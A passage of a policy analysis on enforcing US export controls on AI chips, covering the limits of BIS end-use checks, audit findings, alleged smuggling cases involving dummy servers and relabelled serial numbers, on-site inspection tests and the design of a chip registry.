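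In the other dispute, the auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check to keep the risk acceptably low. BIS refused, arguing that the answer depends on the administration's priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that an "arbitrary number" would push officers to rush visits.

The objection has some merit. A quota counts an easy visit the same as a hard one, and an officer who is behind near the end of the fiscal year will prefer to visit ten trading companies in one Singapore office tower rather than a single data centre in Johor. But the auditors had asked BIS to calculate how many checks would be enough, not to set a quota. They also noted that BIS already sets numerical targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. The auditors seem to have the better case. When BIS asks Congress to pay for 65 people overseas, it ought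 to be able to explain how many checks they are meant to make and what those checks could be expected to catch.

### Why the hit rate does not measure diversion

Of the 676 checks aimed at Russia and Belarus, 132 (19.5 percent) ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating. BIS cited this rate to the auditors as proof that its checks were effective, but most of the 132 were unverified. Officers found signs of a violation in only 38 of the 676 checks (5.6 percent).

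The specialists chose shipments that looked suspicious rather than a random sample, so the hit rate of 5 to 20 percent does not show what share of all such shipments are diverted. The rate depends on how good the specialists are at picking out diverted shipments as well as on how much diversion there is.

Suppose that 10,000 shipments leave in a year and BIS checks 100 of them. Suppose also that every check gives the right answer and that 20 of the 100 turn out to be diversions. These invented cases all fit that result:

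| How well the specialists choose | Diverted shipments | Found | Missed | True rate of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times better than chance | 200 | 20 | 180 | 2% |
| No better than chance | 2,000 | 20 | 1,980 | 20% |
| Half as well as chance | 4,000 | 20 | 3,980 | 40% |

The last row can happen if smugglers know what makes a shipment look suspicious and avoid it. The general relation is:

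rate of diversion = hit rate × (share of all shipments checked ÷ share of diverted shipments checked)

BIS knows what share of its checks find a problem, and it could calculate what share of all shipments it checks. But it cannot know what share of diverted shipments it checks, because it does not know how many shipments are diverted.

The same problem undermines BIS's claim that the hit rate proves the checks are effective. The checks did catch some violators, but a 20 percent hit rate could result from excellent targeting when diversion is rare or from poor targeting when diversion is common. To tell which, BIS would have to check some randomly chosen shipments and compare the results. The Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

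The trend in the Russia figures is hard to interpret. Unfavorable ratings rose from about 1 percent of checks in fiscal year 2022 to 7 percent in 2023. Diversion to Russia may well have increased, since the new export controls began only in February 2022. But BIS also made nearly three times as many of these checks in the second year, and the specialists may have learned where to look. Comparing programmes is also difficult. BIS told the Senate subcommittee's staff that about 25 percent of all its checks end in an unfavorable or unverified rating. That is higher than the Russia figure, but the difference doesn't show that Russia's suppliers are more honest than the average buyer.

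Real ratings also contain errors. An honest company can fail because a letter was lost, and a dishonest one can pass, as the data centre does in the Johor example. If many dishonest chip buyers pass, a low hit rate among chip buyers is weak evidence that the chips are where they should be.

### The faults that auditors had already found in 2020

BIS already knew about much of this from March 2020, when the Office of Inspector General audited the monitoring of end-use checks and found several of the same problems. The May 2026 audit summarises those earlier results.

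| What auditors found in 2020 | What they found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specialists used different methods to choose checks | They still did |
| BIS could not adequately tell whether checks met its targeting criteria | Supervisors had no process for making sure that they did |
| Some checks stayed open for years without a final rating | 38 checks in China and Hong Kong had been open for more than a year |
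| Some data were inaccurate or late | Supporting records were missing for 111 of 157 checks |
| BIS did not regularly screen unlicensed exports for prohibited parties | The auditors did not report on this again |

BIS agreed in 2020 to write standard procedures and has produced some guides. The 2026 audit found that the guides contained instructions for entering data into the case management system but not enough detail to help a specialist identify a high-risk shipment. BIS has now promised to revise its guidance and training again. It also says it is working on automated tools for finding suspicious shipments, depending on funding.

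Lack of money is a fair excuse for part of this record. The core computer systems date from 2006, according to the Senate subcommittee's staff, and BIS could not have replaced them with a budget that had been roughly flat since 2010, adjusted for inflation. But it costs very little to write down how specialists should choose shipments to check, or to have a supervisor review open checks monthly.

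The last row of the table may matter most for AI chips, because many sales in Southeast Asia needed no licence until November 2026. If BIS was still not regularly screening unlicensed exports, a buyer on one of its own lists could have gone unnoticed unless the seller checked.

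## What can an inspector establish at a data centre?

The officer in the Johor example saw 64 genuine servers in a working data centre, but the 64 servers from the order were in China. "The servers are there" combines several claims, and an officer can prove some of them without proving the rest.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists and could use the servers | Registration, a lease, an electricity supply, staff on site | Good against a shell company, poor against a real company that resells what it buys |
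| The right number of servers is present | The officer's own count, compared with sales records | Good for the number of machines, if the count covers the whole site |
| The servers contain the declared chips | A look inside an opened casing, or a test on a running server | Strong, but only for the servers opened or tested |
| They are the very units the seller exported | Serial numbers on labels, or identifiers read from the powered chips | Weak from labels, strong from the chips |
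| They will still be there next month | Another visit | A single visit cannot show this |

Documents can support any of these claims, but an invoice or a customs declaration only records what somebody declared. Prosecutors allege false or misleading documents in all three criminal cases below.

### A real company with enough room

An officer can often find out in one visit whether a company exists, and this is enough to stop some smugglers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with trying to buy controlled chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*). According to The Washington Times (2026), one of the men, Tommy Shad English, allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company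 in October 2023. He signed a certification that the servers were not destined for China, and later paid more than $20 million of the price. The sale fell through because a further review could not verify the end user in Thailand. In April 2024 he allegedly tried to buy 500 servers for a second Thai company, and that deal also failed.

Neither the signed form nor the $20 million showed that there was a real end user, so someone had to go and look for one. Nvidia told CRN that "our due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers received no GPUs from the company (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The case supports Nvidia's claim for buyers of this kind, but it cannot show how many better-prepared buyers got through.

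The buyer in a Taiwanese case was better prepared. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people over the resale to China of servers built by Supermicro, a California company, according to *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a court report from 聯合新聞網, the news site of Taiwan's United Daily News. (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* puts the number at nine.) The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and an executive at Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary. The charges are breach of trust and forgery.

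Supermicro had sold 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a company called Feihu Technology, which was to keep them in another company's data centre. On 10 September 2025, Supermicro and Nvidia sent staff to inspect the site. Prosecutors say that Feihu had passed off a price quotation from the data centre's operator as a lease, and that the space it rented could not support 130 such servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly knew this, kept it from Nvidia's reviewers, and pressed Nvidia to speed up the sale before the review was finished.

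The visitors saw a real data centre, but Feihu did not own it. To find out whether Feihu could use the servers, they needed to know how much space and electricity Feihu itself had under contract. A server with eight chips of this class draws more than 10 kilowatts at full load, so 130 servers would need well over a megawatt. A power supply of that size is much harder to fake than a lease, but the operator would have had to provide the figure, and its project manager is one of the eight defendants. He denies the charges and told the court that his company was like a landlord.

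A customs requirement eventually exposed the group. When the last 56 servers were about to leave for another destination via Japan, Taiwanese customs demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. One of the men allegedly forged documents for the application, and the forgery was discovered.

### What the count is compared with

As the Johor example showed, a count means little without an independent figure for the whole site. That figure has to come from the sellers' records, and there may be several sellers in different countries.

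Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company, suggests how hard those records can be to get. The Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it had been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed and Supermicro, since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*). The ministry complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro and said it had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive and that Megaspeed had never been its customer.

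Singapore's police have powers there that visiting American officers lack. But after 21 months the ministry was still asking for help with a company based in California. It presumably wanted sales records, among other things, because these would show what the companies under investigation had bought.

The ministry also said that it had too little evidence to establish that a former Megaspeed executive had committed the offences it was investigating. That doesn't settle where Megaspeed's chips are. US authorities have reportedly examined whether the company helped China obtain restricted chips, but Mint reports no finding. Even a complete count of the chips would not show who was using them over the internet.

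### The case against three people linked to Supermicro

A criminal case in Manhattan includes an unusually detailed account of a faked inspection. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. The following account is the prosecution's version, as set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

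Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China. Nobody had a licence to send them there. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies having received the banned hardware.

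Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At the roughly $50,000 per chip that CNAS cites, this would be around 6,000 servers with eight chips each. Most of them ended up in China, according to the indictment, including at least $510 million worth bought between late April and mid-May 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

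To satisfy the auditors, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. The Justice Department published photographs of some of them staged in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that, according to the indictment, one auditor didn't see the dummies in person, and Sun instead supplied photographs and videos while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

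In December 2025 the Commerce Department conducted a post-shipment verification. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for the visit. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers on both the boxes and the machines, and repacked them in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

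The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it convinced the officer. Either way, a grand jury indicted the three men about three months later.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors (Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The March charges had included only the first three. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

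The plea establishes that Sun took part in these conspiracies, but not every detail in the indictment. The Indian Express attributes the dummy servers and the false statements to the indictment, not to anything Sun admitted in court. The plea doesn't bind Liaw or Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was set for 2 November 2026. Later that month, Mint still described the allegations as not established in court. Chang was a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Supermicro says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

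### Which test exposes which deception

The New York case and the Johor example are almost opposites. In Johor, the officer sees real, working servers that belong to a different order. In New York, the replicas allegedly carried labels meant to match the order but could not have run any software. This is what various tests would probably have shown in each case:

| Test | Johor example | New York case, as alleged |
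|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and customs papers | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |
| Counting the servers from one order | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |
| Counting the whole site against all purchases | 64 servers missing | Nothing wrong, if there are enough dummies |
| Comparing serial numbers on labels | Wrong numbers | Nothing wrong after relabelling |
| Switching servers on | Nothing wrong | The servers don't work |
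| Reading identifiers from the chips | Wrong numbers | No identifiers to read |

Only the test in the last row exposes both deceptions. Each of the cheaper tests misses at least one, and someone who knows which test is coming can prepare for it.

Another clue in the New York inspections was that the dummies stood in warehouses, and were in boxes for the December visit. An AI server earns no money in storage, and it loses value as newer models come out. A company can have an honest reason to store servers for a while, such as an unfinished building, but the officer can then ask to see the building. The alleged false leases suggest that Company-1 expected someone to ask.

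Opening a casing is a moderately useful check. It should expose an empty shell, but the Justice Department does not describe what was inside the dummies, so it is hard to know how convincing they would have looked when opened. Some Nvidia models are also difficult to tell apart by eye, so an officer would probably need a technician or good reference photographs.

### Labels and electronic identifiers

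An inspector can't confirm that a server is the one originally sold just by reading the serial number on its sticker, because stickers can be moved. Tom's Hardware reports that workers moved the serial numbers from the real servers to the dummies. The Justice Department says only that Sun and the broker removed and attached stickers. If the stickers did come from the real servers, an officer with a perfect list of serial numbers from Supermicro would have found that every label matched.

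The relabelling also suggests that the two men expected the officer to look at serial numbers. So recommending that BIS start checking serial numbers would not be enough if the officer only reads them from the outside.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also store identifiers electronically. Software included with Nvidia's drivers can display each GPU's serial number in a running server, along with a second unique number that isn't on any label. An officer can read the numbers for all eight chips in a server within seconds and compare them with the seller's list. Moving the labels to another machine doesn't change the numbers stored in its GPUs.

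The officer has to trust the screen, because the operator controls the computer that displays the numbers. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips offer a way to check without trusting that computer. Each contains a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, that can sign messages. If the officer supplies a new message, Nvidia's certificates can confirm that the signature came from one particular genuine chip. Nvidia developed this feature so that customers could trust the hardware on which they process confidential data. Using it for export checks would require Nvidia's help and some software for the officer.

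There are practical obstacles as well:

- A server in a box has to go into a rack with enough power and cooling before anyone can read its chips.
- A server in use may be working for a customer who does not want an interruption.
- Chips fail, and the operator replaces them, so some honest servers will contain chips that they did not have when they left the factory. Repair records should explain the difference.

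These are reasons to test a few servers rather than all of them, but they are weaker reasons to test none, as an officer does when accepting a warehouse full of closed boxes.

The bigger obstacle is that the officer lacks a list of the chips the seller delivered. Without one, an electronic identifier can show that a chip is genuine but not that it belongs to the order under inspection. The old servers in Johor would all have passed a check of their chips' identifiers. Nvidia and the server builders presumably have most of the information needed for the list, but BIS doesn't require it in its new monthly reports. A chip registry would be one way to give the officer the list. The next section considers whether a registry would have exposed the New York scheme.

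### How much notice helps the company

Setting up thousands of replicas takes time and many workers. Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* quotes a Wall Street Journal passage about messages in which executives including Liaw allegedly discussed bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, before auditors came. They allegedly also discussed meals and a 20-person shuttle bus. A company needs to know the inspection date in advance to plan an operation like this, and would struggle to organise it with a day's notice.

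BIS also lists in its letter the transactions it wants to confirm. In the New York case, the brokers could have learned from such a list which labels to prepare, although the public accounts don't show what notice Company-1 received.

BIS can rarely make a surprise visit when it needs the company's consent, but it can announce a visit without saying what it will test. The letter could ask for access to all controlled chips on the site and to a powered rack, and the officer could choose on the day which servers to open or switch on. This would take up perhaps an hour of an honest company's time, but a dishonest company would have to make every server pass every test, which would require owning the real chips.

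Visiting sooner after the letter would also help, but arranging a trip around embassies, ministries and flights takes time. BIS could probably learn more by choosing which servers to check on the day of the visit than by arriving sooner.

An auditor who lets the company choose and photograph the evidence hasn't inspected anything, and neither has an officer who counts only the row of servers that the manager points to.

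### After the officer leaves

Even the best test shows only the state of the site on the day it is done. According to 聯合新聞網, the project manager in the Taiwanese case told the court that customers in the industry commonly move servers. He said this in his own defence, but it is plausible, because companies change data centres, sell old equipment and send servers away for repair. An officer who returns to find an empty rack therefore has reason to ask questions, but does not yet have proof of a violation.

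Repeat visits add little if they all use the same weak test. The New York indictment describes an inspection by the manufacturer in August 2025 and another by the government in December, and prosecutors say that some of the same dummies were on display both times. If both sets of inspectors only counted boxes and read labels, the second visit would have added almost nothing to the first, and two favorable results would have made Company-1 look more reliable.

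A second visit is more useful if officers can compare what they see with a record of the first. An officer could record the electronic identifiers of a few chips and ask to see the same chips next time, or put numbered seals on some casings so that opening a casing breaks its seal. Photographs can also help, because a replica that carries one serial number in August and another in December will have the same scratches. These comparisons depend on Supermicro's auditors and BIS sharing what they have, and on BIS keeping better records than the Office of Inspector General found.

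Even if each visit is well documented, a company can move chips between visits. In those few weeks in spring 2025, Company-1 bought servers worth at least $510 million, or about 1,300 eight-chip servers at the CNAS price. BIS has so few officers in the region that it is unlikely to return to a particular data centre every few weeks. A company that passes a thorough check in January could therefore send its chips to China in February and have many months before anyone asks to see them again.

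## What would a chip registry record?

An officer at a data centre can count servers, open a few and read their chips' identifiers, but has no list to compare them with. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) treats this as a primary enforcement problem, because BIS has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be. A chip registry would supply the list, and its usefulness would depend mostly on who has to report what, and how soon.

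### The record of one chip

The record below is a composite, because no published proposal sets out every field and deadline. CNAS wants a report whenever someone resells, loses or destroys a chip. Many of the fields come from reports that BIS already collects, and the rest are details an officer would need. The chip in the record is one of the 512 in the invented order for Johor.

| Event | Who reports | What goes into the record | Deadline |
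|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Electronic identifier, model, processing performance | Before the chip leaves the factory |
| Assembly | Server builder | The server's serial number, linked to its eight chips | Before shipment |
| First sale | Seller | Buyer and its ultimate parent, delivery address, licence number or exemption, date | Start of the next month |
| Installation | Owner | Street address, operator of the building, date of first use | One month |
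| Move to another site | Owner | New address, date | One month, or in advance if the chip crosses a border |
| Resale | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer | New owner and parent, new address | One month |
| Repair swap | Owner | Faulty chip out, replacement in | One month, in a batch |
| Loss or theft | Owner | Date, place, police report | A few days |
| Destruction | Owner and recycler | Date, place, identifiers of the scrapped chips | One month |

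If the server builder records which eight chips went into each server, an officer can check whether the chips inside match the sticker on the server. This guards against the kind of relabelling alleged in the New York case.

Both the seller and the buyer need to report a resale because otherwise a dishonest owner could register a sale to a company that doesn't exist and escape responsibility for the chip. One person can own both companies, so the buyer's confirmation doesn't rule out a fake sale, but it gives BIS a second company to visit.

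Repairs would probably produce most of the updates. CNAS estimates that about 5 percent of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, fail each year in heavy use. It reached this rough figure by taking the rate implied by the A100's specification, which is below 1 percent, and multiplying it by about five, because GPUs in one large supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their specification implied. At 5 percent a year, the Johor site would replace about two of its 2,112 chips a week.

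Destruction is the most tempting false entry because it closes a chip's record. A smuggler who has sent 100 chips to Shenzhen can claim that a recycler in Johor crushed them, and produce a certificate. The registry should therefore keep the identifiers of scrapped chips, so that if one later turns up in working order, BIS can identify who falsely reported it destroyed. BIS could also ask owners for notice before they scrap a large batch, so that it could send someone to watch.

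Advance notice has a precedent in the Data Center Validated End User programme, under which BIS offered trusted data-centre companies a standing authorisation to receive chips. Some of these companies had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips from one country to another, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme, as Holland & Knight confirms.

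### How the proposals differ

Tim Fist, Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider proposed a chip registry in 2023, and two papers developed the idea that October. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended a registry of the current owners of controlled chips outside the United States. Exporters would report each sale of a chip or of a computer containing one, and BIS would compile the reports in a database or spreadsheet.

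Grunewald and Aird were highly confident in only two of their six recommendations, the registry and more money for BIS. They thought the registry would help BIS with its existing work, let it inspect chips at random, and show the government where large numbers of AI chips were concentrated. They also expected exporters to benefit through clearer rules and better access to foreign markets.

The CNAS paper, published later that month, describes inspections in more detail. Every two weeks, BIS would pick identifiers from the registry at random and give the owners short notice to produce those chips. An owner could mail a chip to a US commercial office abroad, where staff would read its identifier, look for tampering and check the package receipt to see where it was mailed from. If the owner failed to produce the chip, BIS could investigate, visit, or issue a temporary denial order to stop further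 purchases. CNAS would consider exempting small purchases, such as those of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remained a small part of the market.

In a June 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist recommended a narrower notification duty, under which BIS would be told within a month of any change of location or ownership involving more than 100 items. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have gone further by authorising the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and to require licence holders to supply the information.

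The 100-item floor would spare honest companies a lot of filing, but it would also make the count less informative. If an officer in a country where resales need no licence finds 90 chips fewer than the registry lists, the owner can say that it sold them last spring and had no duty to report the sale. Because that may be true, the officer would learn very little from the count.

The effect of the floor also depends on what BIS counts as an item, since it controls both chips and the servers that contain them. The missing equipment in Johor is 64 servers containing 512 chips, and the owner would have to report the move only if BIS counted chips. The difference is larger for newer machines. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* describes a single system with 72 Nvidia chips. A hundred of those hold 7,200 chips, enough for a serious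 AI project. The floor would have to be a number of chips and apply to an owner's total over several months, so that nobody could avoid reporting by selling 99 at a time.

### What BIS already receives

The closest thing to a registry in current law is the set of monthly reports that the November 2026 rule requires. The new section 743.10 of the EAR makes these reports a condition of the licence exemption for American-owned recipients in the five newly controlled countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter files them, not the recipient.

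This comparison uses the list of required contents in National Law Review:

| What an officer would want to know | Monthly report | Full registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the chips, and who owns that company | Yes | Yes |
| Any additional end users | Yes | Yes |
| How many chips, and which product | Yes | Yes |
| Which individual chips | No | Yes |
| Which building they are in | The destination, but not necessarily the building | Yes |
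| Whether the owner has installed them | No | Yes |
| Whether the owner has since moved, repaired, lost or scrapped them | No | Yes |

Reports are due on the first business day of the month after the sale, so an exporter has four weeks to report a sale made on Monday 4 January 2027 but only a weekend to report one made on Friday 29 January. An exporter with only a weekend will report what is on the invoice and will have no time to check whether the servers have arrived at the right building.

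BIS should still learn of lawful resales. If an American cloud company in Malaysia sells its servers to a Malaysian company, the sale is an in-country transfer that needs a licence. If it sells them to another American-owned company, the exemption presumably requires another monthly report. But if the company moves its servers from Johor to Kuala Lumpur for the same use, the move isn't a transfer, and BIS would not learn of it.

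When a buyer needs a licence, BIS gets some of the same information from the application. As of August 2026, the regulations in CustomsMobile required the application to include a purchase order and the chips' total processing performance, and BIS generally limited the licence to the quantity on the order. For chips going to China under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, a third-party laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory could easily record the identifiers during this review.

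BIS also gets some figures from chip manufacturers. As of March 2026, *Part 743* of the EAR, which covers special reports, required them to report every quarter on the advanced chips they made for certain designers, with product names and quantities. They could leave out designers that BIS had individually approved, and these probably include the large American companies whose chips smugglers want most.

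The same chapter already required serial numbers in reports on certain powerful computers and on thermal cameras. If National Law Review's list is complete, BIS chose not to ask for them when it wrote the rule for AI chips.

The sellers have the missing serial numbers. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a system built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg had found serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the numbers to servers it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It said it did not know how the servers had got to Shanghai, and that the customer had assured it in writing that they would not be diverted.

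The Straits Times reports that Gigabyte had not heard from US officials about the case and believed it had since sent the same customer more small shipments. Gigabyte matched the numbers with a customer in only three days, but it did so about a year after the sale, and only because reporters had obtained the documents. If BIS had held Gigabyte's list, an officer could have asked to see that system in Malaysia in early 2026.

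BIS could already make a rough count of the chips each company in the five countries has received since 19 November 2026 by adding up the licences and monthly reports. With that count, it could notice that 64 servers were missing from a new data centre, but not that someone had replaced them with 64 others. The count also wouldn't include the 200 older servers in Johor.

### What the officer would gain

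With a full registry, the officer in Johor would know on arrival that 2,112 chips are registered to the site. The managers could no longer pass off old servers as new ones, because the officer would count the chips in the whole building and find only 1,600. The officer could also read a few identifiers and see that they belong to the earlier purchase. Either check would expose the substitution without relying on the managers' invoices.

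A complete registry would also help BIS choose which sites to visit, because it would cover the direct shipments from Taiwan that export filings miss. A specialist could use it to list every site in Southeast Asia with more than 1,000 chips, or every company whose holdings have doubled in three months.

A registry would reveal some problems without a site visit. Suppose a company in Bangkok sends 1,000 chips to China but continues to list them as its own. A year later, a repair agent in Singapore returns ten of them to the manufacturer on behalf of another customer. The registry would then show two companies claiming the same ten chips, and at least one of them would have to explain why. This works only if the chips reach someone who reports to the registry, and the data centre in Shenzhen that is using the other 990 won't register them.

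A building full of chips with no entry in the registry would also be suspicious, though its operator may be new and have forgotten to file. If the chips came from a diverted shipment, an officer could use their identifiers to find the last registered holder, who would have to explain how the chips left its possession. At present the officer has to trace them through invoices, some of which may be false.

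A registry would also help investigators interpret the absence of chips at a site. According to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), a senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times that police had found server racks but no GPUs at the premises of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The police said that the FBI had asked them to investigate but that they had not carried out any searches. Megaspeed, which Washington blacklisted in November, denies wrongdoing. Even if the official's account is correct, racks without GPUs prove little unless investigators know how many GPUs, if any, the company had said it would keep there. A registry would record that number.

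### Would a registry have exposed the dummy servers?

A registry of paper entries alone would probably not have exposed the dummy servers in the New York case. Supermicro would have truthfully reported selling the servers to Company-1, which would then have falsely reported keeping them at the declared address. An officer who checked the several thousand serial numbers in the registry would have found matching numbers on the dummies.

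The registry could have made things worse, because labels that match an official list look like strong evidence, and an officer might then have seen less reason to open a box. The list only helps if the officer compares it with identifiers read from working chips, which the dummies could not have supplied.

An officer who can insist on switching on a server doesn't need a registry to identify a dummy, because a dummy won't start. The registry becomes useful when smugglers adapt to that test. They might keep 50 real servers among the replicas and offer those for the demonstration. An officer with the registry can instead choose servers from the list and ask to see those particular chips running. The smugglers would then pass only if the officer happened to choose chips they had kept.

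The registry might also have given BIS reason to question Company-1 before anyone travelled. Running the roughly 6,000 servers that Company-1 allegedly bought would take more than 60 megawatts. If Company-1 had reported them as installed, BIS could have asked which power company supplied the site. If it had reported them as stored, BIS could have asked why it was leaving $2.5 billion worth of servers to lose value in a warehouse while ordering more. Supermicro's own compliance staff grew suspicious of the orders without a registry. But two of the people charged were senior enough to work on getting the holds removed, and they would have had less influence over a BIS analyst.

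The Supermicro case also shows why more than one company should report. If only the server builder filed the list of chips, a dishonest manager there could leave some out. The chip designer knows which chips it supplied to each builder, so BIS could compare the two lists and ask about any chips that appear only in the designer's. Two companies' records are harder to falsify than one's, but the check could still fail if people at both companies were involved. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged both an Nvidia manager and a Supermicro executive over the same sale.

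### Would it burden the sellers?

Sellers would have to send BIS a list of identifiers for each sale, and every owner abroad would have to report what it later did with the chips. The sellers' reporting seems to require little extra work. Gigabyte evidently keeps serial numbers by customer, and any company that honours warranties has its own reasons to keep such records. Exporters to American-owned companies in the five countries already file a monthly report and could attach the identifiers to it as a file.

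The burden would be heavier for owners, especially small organisations. A large data centre already tracks its hardware and could automate most of the work. A university with two servers would need to know that the duty exists, remember it when a chip breaks four years later and find the right form. This is a good reason for a modest exemption, like the one CNAS suggested.

The comparison should also include what happens without a registry. The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told server builders to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the November rule. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the report is right, the new licence requirement costs sellers far more than filling in a spreadsheet would.

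A registry would not replace licences by itself. But BIS has already exempted American-owned recipients in exchange for reports, and it could offer the same terms to a Malaysian company that registers its chips and opens its site to inspection. CNAS proposed a similar exchange in 2023, suggesting that the data be collected through a licence that BIS would normally approve. For the industry, the prospect of an exemption is probably the best argument for the registry.

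### Secrecy and security

A registry would contain information that companies guard closely. A competitor could use it to work out how much computing capacity a cloud company has, how fast it is growing and which supplier it prefers. The 2018 Act already keeps licensing and enforcement information from the public, which should protect data that BIS collects as a licence condition. Whether the Act would protect reports on sales that need no licence is less certain, so Congress would do well to protect those reports explicitly.

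Theft of the registry's data is harder to guard against. A complete registry would list the street address of every controlled chip outside the United States. Foreign intelligence services would want it, and so would smugglers, who could copy real identifiers onto false labels. BIS is not an obvious choice to keep the registry secure, because its computer systems are ageing. The spreadsheet that Grunewald and Aird mention as an option would be convenient but very easy to copy.

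Chip designers and server builders could instead keep the detailed lists, and BIS could request the identifiers for a site shortly before a visit. There would then be no central database to steal. But BIS would depend on the cooperation of companies that may not want to know where their products have gone, and Singapore has already complained about Supermicro's cooperation. A better compromise might be that BIS holds the totals for each company and site, while an independent custodian holds the identifiers and releases them site by site. BIS could then compare totals without holding the sensitive list.

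### Old chips and stale records

A registry that began in 2027 would not include chips sold before then. CNAS estimated in October 2023 that about one million controlled chips had already gone abroad, and the number must be much higher now. If the registry covered only new chips, a dishonest data-centre operator could claim that any unregistered server predated it.

BIS could ask owners to declare the chips they hold on the starting date, and ask sellers for their past sales. Neither list would be complete, but comparing them would reveal discrepancies that BIS could investigate. A company that had already sent 500 chips to China would have to either declare chips it could not show inspectors or omit chips that the seller had reported selling to it. If it claimed to have resold them, it would have to name the buyer. Gigabyte's quick answer suggests that sellers can search their sales records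 at least a year back. Records for much older chips may be poor, but those chips are also worth less to a smuggler.

Even a complete registry goes out of date. Companies merge, move and go bankrupt, and people forget to report repairs. If the Johor data centre replaced 5 percent of its chips a year and reported none of the replacements, about 200 of its 2,112 identifiers would be wrong after two years. An officer who checked 20 chips would expect about two not to match the registry, even at an honest site. Smugglers could hide a small substitution among such errors, but they would struggle to hide the substitution of 512 chips.

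The usual remedy is to ask every owner to confirm its list once a year, and to give priority to sites that don't reply. The confirmation could be automatic for chips in use, since the owner's software can read their identifiers without interrupting the work. This would catch repairs that owners forgot to report, but not deliberate lies, because the owner runs the software.

BIS would also have to record resales promptly. After one company failed a check, BIS took 706 days to add it to its internal watch list. If it took as long to record a resale, the officer would visit the wrong company. The registry would need its own staff and a system that updates automatically when a report arrives, and Congress would have to fund both.

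### Can BIS make foreign owners report?

BIS claims broad authority over chips abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the November rule's restrictions on serving Chinese customers apply to whoever possesses the equipment, even a company that had no part in the original export. A&O Shearman likewise describes a requirement that applies to whoever holds the chips, regardless of who first exported them.

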